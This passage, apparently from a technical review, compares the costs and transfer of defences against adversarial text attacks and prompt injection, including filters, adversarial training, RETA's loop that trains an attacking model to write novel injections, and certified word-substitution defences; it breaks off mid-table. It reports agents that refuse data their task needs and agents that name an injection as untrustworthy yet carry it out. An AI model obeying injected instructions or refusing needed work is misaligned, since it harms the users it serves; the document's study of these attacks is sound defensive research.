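He and colleagues reduced the computation and memory LAT needs by training only a small correction to the model's internal numbers and using a slimmed-down copy of the model to search for attacks. These changes cut computation by 29.6% on average. On a three-billion-parameter model, peak memory fell from 56 to 15 gigabytes, which may matter more to a team with one modest processor.

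Saving computation this way weakens the protection, as the table above shows, especially if the copy is made too small. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, removing a quarter of the neurons in certain layers of the copy cut computation by about 20% but raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised it to 89%, because attacks found on the copy no longer resembled those that worked on the full model.

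Defenders can also prepare the attacks before training begins. In image recognition, *The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to produce harmful changes to pictures. At the start of each round, the method resets the classifier under attack so that the network can't specialise in one model's weaknesses. Once trained, the network stays fixed and alters each training picture in a single pass, with no search.

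On one RTX 4090 graphics card, standard adversarial training took 10 hours 43 minutes. Training with the prepared changes took 6 hours 58 minutes with one mix of ordinary image alterations and 2 hours 1 minute with another. The two mixes gave higher clean accuracy (92.3% and 91.4%, against 78.5% for standard training) but lower accuracy under the PGD attack (48.8% and 33.6%, against 68.0%). The PGD comparison favours the standard model, which was trained on that attack. The standard model also scored only 49.0% under FGSM, a one-step attack that is normally weaker than PGD, so the two tests may have used different settings, and the difference in protection is less clear than the time saved.

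For text, the nearest equivalent is SecPO's published training set. Developers who use it skip the 240 trials per example, and Chen and colleagues report that training on it cut attack success rates by factors of 2.5 to 22.5. Later teams therefore avoid most of the work of generating attacks, but they still have to train and test their models, and find new attacks when the old ones stop being representative.

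### What a run-time defence adds to each input

Gupta and colleagues timed their rewriter, ATINTER, on 200 texts, half of them attacked. Classifying a text took an average of 95 milliseconds with ATINTER and 22 with SHIELD, a defence that retrains the last layer of the classifier. The three-billion-parameter version of ATINTER, which protected best, would need far more computation.

Smoothing can require more computation. Li and colleagues averaged the classifier's outputs over 100 altered copies of each news item and 16 of each film review. The copies all run through one model, so smoothing needs no memory for extra models. A processor can also handle many copies at once, so the delay may grow much less than the computation. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tested the SmoothLLM jailbreak defence with only two copies of each prompt, which adds a single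 query.

By the counting rule, running a classifier on 99 extra copies for smoothing takes about 198 operations per weight and token, and 30 steps of FreeLB++ take about 180. Smoothing one incoming text therefore takes slightly more computation than one round of FreeLB++ training on a text of the same length. If a developer trains on 100,000 texts ten times each, smoothing will have used more computation than all of the training after about 900,000 inputs.

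A language-model filter adds at least one call to another model. In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) timed their own filter and PromptArmor on two OpenAI models.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, trivial question | 1.54 s | 5.60 s |
| PromptArmor | 1.63 s | 13.15 s |
| PromptSleuth | 1.78 s | 13.61 s |

The small differences on GPT-4.1-mini are measured against the time the model takes to answer "Who are you?", not the time it takes to do a user's real task. If the filter has to finish before the main model starts, the user waits for the whole filter call, which takes well over a second. The delay also depends on the filter's prompt. In a separate test, the filter took 5.23 seconds with long instructions and 1.35 seconds with medium-length ones, and the long instructions did not consistently improve accuracy. Asking the filter to explain its reasoning raised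 the time from 1.35 to 2.32 seconds.

### A break-even example

Let R be the cost of one retraining, including tests and staff time, and c the cost that a run-time defence adds to each input. Retraining becomes cheaper once the number of inputs passes:

break-even traffic = R / c

If retraining costs R = $10,000 and checking one input costs c = $0.0005, the two approaches cost the same at 20 million inputs. Both figures are invented, but the second is plausible because, at the 2025 prices Wang and colleagues list for GPT-5-mini, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100 costs $0.00045.

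Staff time and testing make up nearly all of that R. At an invented price of $3 per GPU-hour, the 48 GPU-hours from the jailbreak study would cost $144. Counting only that compute, retraining would pay for itself after 288,000 inputs. A team with an automated training process will therefore recover the cost of retraining after far fewer inputs than a team doing it for the first time.

The next table shows what happens when attacks change. All the amounts are invented, and c stays at $0.0005.

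| Situation | Retraining per month | Filter upkeep per month | Break-even inputs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retraining lasts a year | $833 | $0 | 1.7 million |
| New attacks force retraining every month | $10,000 | $0 | 20 million |
| The filter needs monthly updates too | $10,000 | $2,000 | 16 million |
| Automation cuts the cost of retraining | $3,000 | $2,000 | 2 million |

If new attacks require retraining every month instead of once a year, and the filter can handle them without changes, the break-even traffic is twelve times higher. If the filter also needs monthly updates, the break-even traffic depends on the difference between the monthly costs of retraining and of updating the filter.

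Using a small rewriter changes the result more than any of these adjustments. ATINTER takes 73 milliseconds longer per text than SHIELD. If a machine costs a hypothetical $1 per hour, the extra time costs about $0.00002 per text, and a $10,000 retraining would pay for itself after roughly 490 million inputs. For a small classifier, cost alone rarely justifies retraining, although avoiding the delay might.

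Accuracy can outweigh all of this. Suppose retraining makes the model wrong on an extra share d of ordinary inputs, and each mistake costs e:

break-even traffic = R / (c − d × e)

If retraining causes one extra mistake per 100 inputs, and each mistake costs an invented $0.05, d × e is $0.0005 per input, which cancels the saving. Retraining then never pays for itself, however many inputs arrive. A filter that wrongly blocks ordinary inputs has the same kind of cost, and c should include it.

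### Measurements that would settle it

The formula assumes that both defences stop the same attacks, which may not be true. A fair comparison would apply each defence separately to the same model, tune both to the same attack success rate, and then compare costs. The cost of training should include failed runs, attack generation, testing and staff hours as well as the final run. For a run-time defence, the comparison should report the cost and delay per input on the same hardware under realistic traffic, including the slowest few per cent of requests. It should also report how many ordinary inputs each defence causes the system to reject or get wrong.

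The most useful missing measurement is how long each defence lasts. Researchers could freeze a trained model and a filter on the same day, test both every month against newly published attacks, and record when each falls below an agreed standard and how much it costs to restore. The results would replace the invented monthly schedule in the table with a measured one.

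## Whether training protects against attacks it did not include

How often a defender has to retrain depends on whether training against one attack also protects against others. It may not, partly because a text has far more possible altered versions than a training set can hold. If 20 words in a text can each stay the same or be replaced by any of eight substitutes, the text has 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible versions. Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ versions per IMDB film review, and 10²⁷¹ for the review with the most.

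This count doesn't prove that training fails, because models generalise. A spam filter learns from a tiny fraction of all possible emails and still sorts new ones correctly. Similarly, a classifier that learns to treat "film" and "flick" alike in a few hundred reviews may do so in reviews it has never seen.

Generalising to attacks is harder, though, because an attacker looks for inputs the classifier still gets wrong. Suppose training leaves a classifier wrong on only one in a million of those 1.2 × 10¹⁹ versions. A test on 1,000 random versions would find no errors 99.9% of the time, yet the classifier would still be wrong on about 10¹³ harmful versions, and the attacker needs only one. Testers therefore have to search for a trained model's errors, as a real attacker would.

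Jia and colleagues' results suggest that the number of versions matters but is not the only factor. On IMDB, training on randomly altered copies fell far short of certified training. SNLI has less text to alter, because the model judges how two sentences relate and the attacker may change only one of them. There, training on random copies raised accuracy under attack from 41% to 71%, close to the 75% from certified training.

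In both tests, however, the training copies and the attack drew on the same list of substitutes. The tests therefore show how well training on a sample of a known attack protects against the rest of that attack, but provide little evidence about protection against a different one. To measure that protection, researchers have to train on one attack and test on another. They also need to know how much the training helped against the attack it used, because if it helped little there, little protection can carry over.

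### Word swaps and misspellings

Gupta and colleagues included an adversarially trained BERT classifier among the baselines for their rewriter, ATINTER. They don't name the attack that supplied its training examples, but it was probably TextFooler, because they describe the other four attacks as the test of unseen attacks. The table shows the classifier's "adversarial accuracy" before and after training.

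| Dataset | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.8 → 5.7 | 31.3 → 23.1 | 33.9 → 34.6 | 13.4 → 13.2 | 18.6 → 10.1 |
| MR | 10.7 → 11.3 | 37.3 → 34.3 | 38.4 → 35.9 | 18.7 → 19.2 | 22.3 → 18.1 |
| MNLI | 1.1 → 2.7 | 4.2 → 6.3 | 19.3 → 20.7 | 2.4 → 3.5 | 4.2 → 6.9 |
| AG News | 18.2 → 19.1 | 47.7 → 49.1 | 84.8 → 83.4 | 43.2 → 44.1 | 38.9 → 39.7 |

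The largest changes are drops of more than eight points on SST-2 under TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which both use misspellings. MR, the other set of film reviews, shows smaller drops under both attacks. If the training examples came from TextFooler, they contained swapped words but no misspellings, so it isn't surprising that they failed to help, but it is less clear why the model got worse.

Retraining may have caused these drops by damaging the model in general. SHIELD, which also retrains part of the classifier, shows almost the same drops on SST-2, to 25.1 and 9.7. Both methods also lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by about four points. On MNLI and AG News, adversarial training caused no such drops, and most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance.

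The results are weak evidence about whether protection transfers to other attacks, because the training gave little protection even against TextFooler, with gains of 0.6 to 1.6 points.

This result looks very different from the 2021 benchmark's, where augmentation doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks on AG News. On the same measure, the augmented classifier in the benchmark scored about 41, while Gupta and colleagues' trained classifier scored 19.1. Gupta and colleagues set no query limit and mention no limit on changed words, whereas the benchmark limited both.

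The query limit probably explains little of the gap. For an average AG News item of 44 words, the benchmark allowed 2,200 queries, and TextFooler needed an average of 379 against Gupta and colleagues' trained classifier. The limit on changed words is a more likely explanation. In the benchmark, an attacker who had changed 13 words without success had to stop, while an attacker without that limit could continue. Such a limit does little to protect an undefended classifier, which often fails after a few swaps. This fits the undefended scores in the two studies, which are close at 20.4 and 18.2.

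Even so, the limit on words may not be the whole explanation. If training had made Gupta and colleagues' classifier much harder to fool, TextFooler should have needed many more queries, but the average rose only from 334 to 379. Their training was probably weaker to begin with, perhaps because it used fewer or less suitable examples. A fair test of transfer would need a model that training had clearly strengthened against the original attack.

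### A filter trained on known injections

In *PromptSleuth*, Wang and colleagues tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small filter from Meta with 86 million parameters that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. The filter initially missed 59% of the prompt injections in an existing dataset. After fine-tuning on that dataset, it missed none and raised no false alarms. But when they altered the content of the injections while keeping the structure of their tasks, the fine-tuned filter missed 85%.

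Here the training worked on the known attacks, but most of the protection disappeared when the wording changed. Wang and colleagues report no separate set of test prompts for the perfect score, so the filter may have partly memorised its training data. They also give no score for the original filter on the altered prompts, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning improved performance on them. It helped a little if the original filter would have missed 95 of them, but made the filter worse if the original would have missed only 60.

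Known injections may also be unusually easy to recognise. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small language model, and it reached an F1 score of 0.985 on known attacks. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 1. Logistic regression and support vector machines, both much simpler classifiers, scored above 0.93. The attacks therefore probably share telltale wording, and a model can score highly by learning that wording without learning what an injection is.

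A larger comparison also found that detectors did worse on unfamiliar attacks. DataSentinel, a detector fine-tuned against a simulated attacker, missed no injections on its own benchmark, but it missed 48.8% on AgentDojo and 66.7% on a broader benchmark that Wang and colleagues built. The miss rate of PromptArmor, which has no attack training, rose far less, from 3.7% to 11.7% on AgentDojo and 8.3% on the broader benchmark.

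The exact size of DataSentinel's decline is uncertain. Wang and colleagues also split their benchmark into three levels of difficulty and report that DataSentinel missed 0%, 55% and 28% of attacks on them. An average over the whole benchmark can't be higher than all three, so the 66.7% must come from a different set of prompts or contain an error. Wang and colleagues also used the benchmark to show the advantages of their own filter.

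### What image recognition found

Researchers who work on images have studied this question for longer and with more attacks. In 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 image classifiers against various attacks and proposed a test with six attacks that defenders should not use in training. These included simulated fog, simulated snow and warping of the picture. For each attack, a model's score was:

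score = 100 × (the model's total accuracy at six attack strengths) / (the best total accuracy achieved by training on that attack)

A score of 100 means a model does as well against an unseen attack as models trained on it. Without adversarial training, the average score over the six attacks was 14.0. The best model trained only on small pixel changes scored 50.7, so a good deal of the protection transferred.

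Training against stronger versions of the known attack eventually reduced protection against unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues trained one group of models against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. When they raised that amount from 4 to 32, the score against the training attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against the six unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who looked only at the first score would have chosen a model with less protection against the unseen attacks.

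Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out when transfer should succeed. Let S be the changes the defender trains against and T a larger set, containing S, that the real attacker may use. L_S and L_T are the model's average losses under the most harmful change in each set. A classifier first turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, and then calculates its answer from them. Let V be the largest distance between the features of any two versions in T of the same input, averaged over inputs. Then:

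L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V

Here σ limits how fast the output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. If σ is 2, ρ is 1 and V is 0.1, the unseen attacks can add at most 0.2 to the average loss. In the film review example, a classifier whose features hardly change when "movie" or "flick" replaces "film" will therefore be safe from both swaps, even if it trained on only one.

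The defender can't calculate V without knowing T, and T is unknown for an unseen attack. Dai and colleagues suggest reducing V for the known attacks, in the hope that it also falls for unknown ones. This is reasonable when the new attacks resemble the old ones, and adding the idea to an existing training method improved accuracy by a reported 21% under one family of attacks. But features that stay steady under synonym swaps may not stay steady under misspellings.

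Defences do much worse against an attacker who can choose among many attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended models on nine kinds of image attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. Defences had improved on average, but every model did worse than random guessing against the attack it handled worst. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, put the best method's worst-case figure at 3.30%.

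That figure depends on a single attack out of 180, and the strongest versions may be too severe for any current model. It is still the relevant figure for a defender whose opponent can try all 180. Dai, Xiang and colleagues concluded that defenders should plan for new attacks to get through. They want a defence to keep some accuracy under a new attack and then recover within a set time, without losing protection against old attacks or accuracy on ordinary inputs.

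A more recent method, described in *Generalizing Robustness from ℓp to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (2025), fine-tunes an already defended image classifier on a mix of attacks and keeps adjusting how often each one appears to balance protection across them. The method reportedly improves overall robustness without reducing accuracy on unattacked images, but someone still has to supply the attacks in the mix. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on adversarial robustness, still ranks protection against the worst of many attacks as the field's most important gap.

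### Rewarding variety in the training attacks

For prompt injection, He and colleagues argue that poor transfer may be a fault of the training examples rather than of training itself. They point out that StruQ and SecAlign build their examples from a handful of templates, so the model learns to resist those templates. They designed their own method, RETA, to train on a wider range of attack strategies.

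Letting an automated attacker write the training examples was not enough. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues used RL-Hammer, which trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when they succeed. The attacking model soon settled on two successful styles and kept producing variations on them. After a Qwen3-4B model was trained on these examples and some fixed templates, the success rate of one unseen attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The average over five held-out attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but two of the five used the attacking model's styles, so they were not really new to the defender.

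RETA therefore rewards the attacking model for novelty as well as success. The attacks come from a loop:

1. The attacking model writes an injection and tries it on an undefended copy of the model.
2. If the injection works, it goes into the defender's training set.
3. Another language model writes a short description of the strategy, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished.
4. The software compares this description with a dictionary of 32 basic strategies and picks out the few that best match it.
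5. A judge model rates from 1 to 5 how fully those basic strategies explain the new injection.

The novelty reward is then:

novelty reward = 1 − (rating − 1) / 4

An injection that the dictionary explains completely is rated 5 and gets no novelty reward, while one rated 2 gets 0.75. Every 50 training steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary to include successful strategies rated 1 or 2. A new strategy therefore earns less once the dictionary covers it, and the attacking model has to look for others.

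To build the dictionary, the software turns each description into a list of numbers and puts the lists side by side in a table X. It then looks for 32 basic lists, V, and a table of weights, A, that make this quantity as small as possible:

½ ‖X − VA‖² + α‖A‖₁

The first term measures how badly the weighted combinations of basic lists reproduce the descriptions. The second is the sum of the weights' sizes multiplied by a constant α, and it favours explanations that use only a few basic strategies. Two injections that use the same trick in different words should therefore end up with similar weights.

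The defender then trains on the collected attacks by reinforcement learning. Before each action, it must write whether anything in the data is meant to redirect it and whether its planned action follows from the user's request. It earns rewards for not carrying out the injected task, for completing the user's task and for the quality of this reasoning. The reasoning reward has the smallest weight, so that the defender can't do well just by describing an attack correctly and then obeying it.

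### RETA's results

He et al. trained their defence on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks and tested it on AgentDojo's messaging, banking, office and travel tasks. Six attacks that adapt their wording to the defended agent's responses succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 3.75% against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% without a defence. Five held-out attacks with fixed wording succeeded on average 2.90% of the time against the defended Qwen model and 1.76% against the defended Llama model.

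The revising attacks used only 40 test cases per model, so RETA's two averages represent seven successes in 240 attempts on Qwen and nine in 240 on Llama. Meta-SecAlign allowed 30 successes on Qwen and 12 on Llama. RETA's advantage on Qwen is probably real, but the smaller difference on Llama could easily be chance.

The next table shows the results on Qwen3-4B when He and colleagues left out parts of the method. The genetic search repeatedly rewrites an injection and keeps the best versions, with up to 200 tries per case. All figures are percentages.

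| Training | Success of held-out fixed attacks | Success of genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
| Fixed templates only | 26.0 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Attacks from the search | 4.2 | 17.5 | 55.7 |
| Full RETA | 2.9 | 7.5 | 60.8 |

Training on fixed templates barely helped and made the agent much worse at ordinary work. Most of the improvement came from replacing the templates with attacks found by the search, which supports the claim that better examples transfer better. However, He and colleagues report the same success rate for held-out attacks (4.19%) and the same share of user tasks completed under attack (51.2%) for a differently trained model in another experiment. One pair of figures may be a copying error and needs checking.

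The comparison also doesn't show whether variety itself helped, because the searched attacks were both more varied and stronger than the templates, and no version in the table used the search without the novelty reward. The evidence for that reward comes from a smaller experiment that trained new defenders on successive batches of attacks. Without the reward, the success rate of ChatInject, a held-out attack, rose from 20% for the first batch to 25% for the fifth. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. Variety seems to have helped, but the run with the reward started much worse and ended only five points better.

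RETA also has drawbacks. Under the revising attacks, the Qwen agent completed 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA, compared with 69.2% with Meta-SecAlign. In the cases that He and colleagues inspected, the agent sometimes refused to use data that the user's task required. Writing out its reasoning also increased the agent's time per task from 3.5 to 9.4 seconds in the messaging tests. In some successful attacks, the agent correctly described the injected request as untrustworthy but still carried it out.

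### What RETA's test attacks leave out

RETA's tests cover attackers who can keep rewriting an injection, but only within a single session. He et al. acknowledge that they did not test attacks that span several turns or hide in an agent's memory until a later session. Both models tested were small by 2026 standards, and the attackers could see only the agent's behaviour, not its internal calculations.

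RETA's definition of an attack is also narrow, because each injection asks for a task different from the user's. Like PromptArmor, RETA may therefore miss an attack that only plants false information, since the agent's actions would still fit the user's request. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem with their own filter, which struggles to distinguish a user's request to book the cheapest hotel from an injected request to book the most expensive one.

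RETA's tests on two other benchmarks also provide more evidence about new tasks than about new attacks. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has different tasks and tools, attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time against RETA and 16.2% against Meta-SecAlign. But at least three of ASB's five attack styles have the same names as styles that RETA's attacking model learned from at the start.

### A direct test of transfer

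Researchers could settle much of this by training copies of one model on different attacks and testing every copy on every attack. For training on attack A and testing on attack B, a useful measure would be:

transfer = (gain under B from training on A) / (gain under B from training on B)

Both gains are increases in accuracy under attack over the undefended model. Suppose the undefended model scores 20% under B, training on B raises this to 60%, and training on A raises it to 35%. The transfer is then 15/40, or about 0.38. Zero means that training on A gives no protection against B, and a negative value means that it lowers accuracy under B. If training on B itself gains almost nothing, as with Gupta and colleagues' baseline under TextFooler, the ratio is meaningless, and the training needs fixing before transfer can be measured.

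A test of whether variety causes the transfer should use training sets of the same size, with attacks that succeed about equally often against the undefended model. One set would use a single strategy, another four and another 16, and the test attacks would use strategies absent from all of them. If transfer rises steadily with the number of strategies, He and colleagues are right about the cause. If it stays flat, their gains probably came from stronger attacks or from the reasoning step.

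Such tests also need more cases. Researchers would need roughly 2,100 attempts against each defence to tell a success rate of 3.75% from one of 5%, which is the difference between RETA and Meta-SecAlign on Llama. Running the six revising attacks on all 420 AgentDojo cases instead of 40 would give 2,520 attempts. The results should include the worst attack as well as the average, since an attacker who finds an attack that works has no reason to use the others.

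## What happens when the attacker picks substitute words from another source

Defences built on a word list face a narrower form of the transfer problem. IBP, SAFER, DNE and ASCC all prepare a classifier for swaps from a list of substitutes the defender draws up in advance. The attacker may use a different list, even if both sides took theirs from well-known embeddings.

### One word in two embeddings

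*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* gives the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, before and after counter-fitting.

| GloVe | Counter-fitted GloVe |
|---|---|
| pricey | costly |
| cheaper | pricy |
| costly | overpriced |
| overpriced | pricey |
| inexpensive | afford |

Suppose the defender uses the first column and the attacker uses the second. A proof over the defender's list covers replacing "expensive" with "costly", "overpriced" or "pricey", but not with "pricy" or "afford". A reader would hardly notice the difference between "pricey" and "pricy", but a classifier may have separate embeddings for them. The defender's list also includes "cheaper" and "inexpensive", which reverse the meaning, so some of the training teaches the classifier to ignore swaps that should change its answer.

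A proof can be correct even when an attack succeeds, if the attack uses a word the proof didn't cover. In the earlier IBP example, the proof showed that "film" and its three listed substitutes all score above zero, so the label stays positive. Now suppose the attacker's source also lists "footage", which the classifier embeds as (0, 4). The score is 2 × 0 − 4 + 2 = −2, so the label becomes negative. The proof is still correct because the only substitutes it covered were "movie", "picture" and "flick".

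### A direct test on AG News

In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues measured how defences perform when their word list differs from the attacker's. TextFooler attacked AG News classifiers with substitute words from the counter-fitted embedding. They ran each defence once with the attacker's list and once with a list from plain GloVe. Undefended BERT's accuracy under attack was 19.1%. The middle columns of the table give each defence's accuracy under attack, and the last column gives the share of its improvement over BERT that was lost with the GloVe list.

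| Defence | Attacker's list | Different list | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 54% |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 63% |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 54% |

For SAFER, the improvement fell by 54%, from 27.5 points to 12.7. The three defences lost between half and two thirds of their benefit, though they still did better than no defence.

They lost this much even though the lists had a lot in common. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also had an entry in the attacker's. For those words, 73% of the defender's substitutes were also in the attacker's list. If every entry had the same number of substitutes, about half of the defender's substitutes would be on both lists.

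A defender needs to know what share of the attacker's words are on the defender's list, but these figures measure the reverse. Suppose the defender lists ten substitutes for a word, and seven of them are among the attacker's 50. Those seven words are 70% of the defender's list but only 14% of the attacker's. The attacker also searches for whichever word does the most damage, so a few missing words can do disproportionate harm.

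The test may slightly exaggerate the effect of the mismatch, because the two lists also differ in quality. Counter-fitting moves words with opposite meanings apart, so the attacker's list probably also had better synonyms. Researchers could separate the two effects by swapping the lists, giving the attacker plain GloVe and the defender the counter-fitted version.

FreeLB++, which trains on altered embeddings and uses no word list, scored 51.5% under the same attack, beating all three list-based defences even when they had the attacker's list. Li and colleagues recommended that future tests assume the defender cannot see the attacker's list.

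### Using a longer list

A defender could combine both columns for "expensive" into a list of seven words, which would cover this attacker. But the list would still contain "inexpensive", and a classifier that must give the same answer for both words can no longer learn much from a comment about price.

SAFER has particular trouble with long lists because it draws random replacements from whole chains of linked words. Zhao and colleagues tested it with Jia and colleagues' larger list and found that many unrelated words became linked. Increasing the randomness to obtain more proofs cut SAFER's clean accuracy from 96% to 82%. Both the extra randomness and the longer list contributed to this loss, but SAFER needs more randomness to prove anything with a long list.

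Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, found a similar drop on IMDB film reviews. SAFER's certified accuracy with BERT fell from 86.4% to 75.8% when they enlarged the sets of random replacements from 50 words to 250.

A longer list has a different drawback for IBP. If the defender adds "footage" to the list for "film", the box has to grow to include it, and the proof fails until training moves the word to a safer position. A longer list can therefore leave fewer texts with a proof while making each proof more useful.

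### The value of a limited guarantee

A guarantee over a known list still has some value because it forces the attacker to use other words, some of which will read oddly or fail a spelling check. The defender also knows exactly which changes the guarantee covers, which testing a classifier against a few attacks can't establish.

Researchers still publish guarantees of this kind. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both define a word's substitutes as its k nearest neighbours within a set distance in an embedding, so their proofs have the same gap as the earlier ones when the attacker uses another source.

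The case for training on a list would be stronger if it also helped against changes outside the list. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that it does with their method CISS, which smooths the numbers passing between a small network and BERT. On IMDB, CISS scored 78.3% under an attack using only listed substitutes. When the attacker also paraphrased sentences or inserted, repeated and deleted words, it scored about 74%. IBP fell from 74.8% to about 67%, and SAFER from 69.2% to about 66%.

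These drops are much smaller than the ones in the benchmark. But some of the additional edits were random, and random edits are easier to withstand than those of TextFooler, which searched the new list for words that would fool the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues' results for CISS are also less encouraging. They used IMDB texts that had fooled an undefended BERT classifier after an attacker reordered, inserted or deleted words. CISS classified only 25% to 33% of them correctly, compared with 71% to 80% for SAFER. On Amazon product reviews, CISS did far better, at 68% to 88%. The IMDB results are so much lower than the others that the set-up may have been faulty. Training on a list may help against other changes, but a defender would have to test each case.

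### Limiting the number of changed words

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed the need for a list. Their defence, RanMASK, limits how many words the attacker may change but lets the attacker replace them with anything, including misspellings. It works as follows:

1. Hide a fixed share of the words in the incoming text, chosen at random.
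2. Have the classifier label the text from the words that remain.
3. Repeat this many times with a new random choice each time.
4. Return the label that comes up most often.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) give a small example in the journal version, which has the same title. An attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". RanMASK makes five copies and hides two words in each. The classifier labels three copies positive, one negative and one neutral, so the final answer is positive. The defender does the same to every text because they can't know which ones an attacker has altered.

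### Why hiding words gives a proof

Suppose a text has h words and each copy leaves k of them visible. The attacker may change up to d words without adding or removing any. The attack can affect only the copies that show at least one changed word, because a copy that hides them all is identical to the corresponding copy of the original text, and the classifier gives both the same label.

There are C(h, k) ways to choose k visible words from h. If none of the visible words may be a changed one, the choice is from the other h − d words, which leaves C(h − d, k) ways. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is therefore at most:

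Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

Let p be the probability that a random copy of the original gets the correct label, and p′ the same probability for the attacked text. Both can be split into two parts:

p = P(correct label and all changed words hidden) + P(correct label and a changed word visible)

p′ = P(same as the first part of p) + P(correct label for the attacked copy and a changed word visible)

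The first parts cancel when p′ is subtracted from p. The worst case for the defender is that the second part of p′ is zero, meaning every copy that shows a changed word now gets a wrong label. The loss can then be no larger than the second part of p. Zeng and colleagues write this part as β × Δ, where β is the probability that a copy of the original gets the correct label, given that it shows at least one of the positions the attacker will change. Hence:

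p′ ≥ p − β × Δ

If p − β × Δ is greater than 0.5, more than half the copies of the attacked text must still get the correct label, so no other label can win. This calculation does not depend on the replacement words, so it holds whether attackers take them from WordNet or BERT, or use random strings of letters.

### A worked example

An average AG News item has 44 words. If RanMASK hides about 90% of them, four remain visible, so h = 44 and k = 4. Suppose 95% of the masked copies get the correct label.

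For five changed words, C(39, 4) is 82,251 and C(44, 4) is 135,751. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.606, so Δ is 0.394. The safest choice is β = 1, because no probability can be higher. The next table shows the results for β = 1 and β = 0.95.

| Words changed | Δ | p − β × Δ with β = 1 | p − β × Δ with β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.327 | 0.623 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 0.394 | 0.556 | 0.576 |
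| 6 | 0.456 | 0.494 | 0.517 |
| 7 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.462 |

With β = 1, the proof covers five changed words and just misses six. With β = 0.95, it covers six.

Even a perfect classifier could not do much better. If it labelled every copy of the original correctly, p and β would both be 1, and the proof would cover at most six changed words because Δ passes 0.5 at seven. In the 2021 benchmark, an attacker could change 13 words in an average AG News item. To prove robustness against 13 changes with β = 1, RanMASK would have to leave only one word visible in each copy, and the classifier would have to name the topic correctly from that word about 80% of the time. RanMASK therefore removes the need to guess the attacker's word list only if the attacker changes few words.

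### Estimating β from random positions

The theorem is correct, but the published procedure for using it has a weak step. The value of β depends on which positions the attacker changes, but Zeng and colleagues estimate it from positions chosen at random. They measure how often copies that show those positions get the correct label, then average the results. The average was very close to p, so in practice they set β equal to p.

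A real attack such as TextFooler starts with the words that contribute most to the correct label, not with random ones. Copies that show those words are more likely than average to get the correct label, so β for those positions can be higher than p.

In the example, the difference is enough to make a certificate false. Suppose six words in the news item are so informative that every copy showing at least one of them gets the correct label, while copies that hide all six get the correct label 90.8% of the time. Then p is still 0.95, since 0.456 + 0.908 × 0.544 = 0.95. If the attacker replaces those six words and every copy that shows one of them changes to the same wrong label, the correct label keeps only 49.4% of the copies and loses. Setting β to 0.95 would have certified this text against any six changes.

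The stated confidence level does not account for this error. It allows for sampling error in RanMASK's estimate of p, but more samples would not correct a value of β taken from the wrong positions. To find the right value for six changes, the defender would need to identify the worst of about seven million possible sets of positions. Setting β to 1, as Levine and Feizi did in the image-recognition method that inspired RanMASK, avoids the problem and reduces coverage here by only one word.

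### What hiding words costs

RanMASK needs no examples of attacks, but it requires retraining the classifier. An ordinary classifier would do badly on a text with nine tenths of its words hidden, so Zeng and colleagues train it on texts with random words hidden. This suits BERT, whose original training also hid words.

Hiding 90% of the words lowered BERT's clean accuracy on AG News by almost three points in the 2021 benchmark. Zeng and colleagues tried hiding different proportions of the words with RoBERTa. The certified columns in this table give the number of changed words against which they could certify at least half of the texts.

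| Words hidden | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, words certified | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, words certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |

All of these certificates set β equal to p, so some of the counts may be too high.

Hiding words works better for news topics than for opinions. A news item about football usually contains several words that reveal the topic, so a few visible words are often enough. The opinion in a short film review may depend on one or two words, and hiding 90% of the text usually hides them too. With that much hidden, the classifier did no better than chance on SST-2.

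Zeng and colleagues also attacked RanMASK with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. These are the results for RoBERTa on AG News. RanMASK averages the classifier's scores here rather than taking a vote, because voting can make a defence look stronger than it is.

| Defence | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
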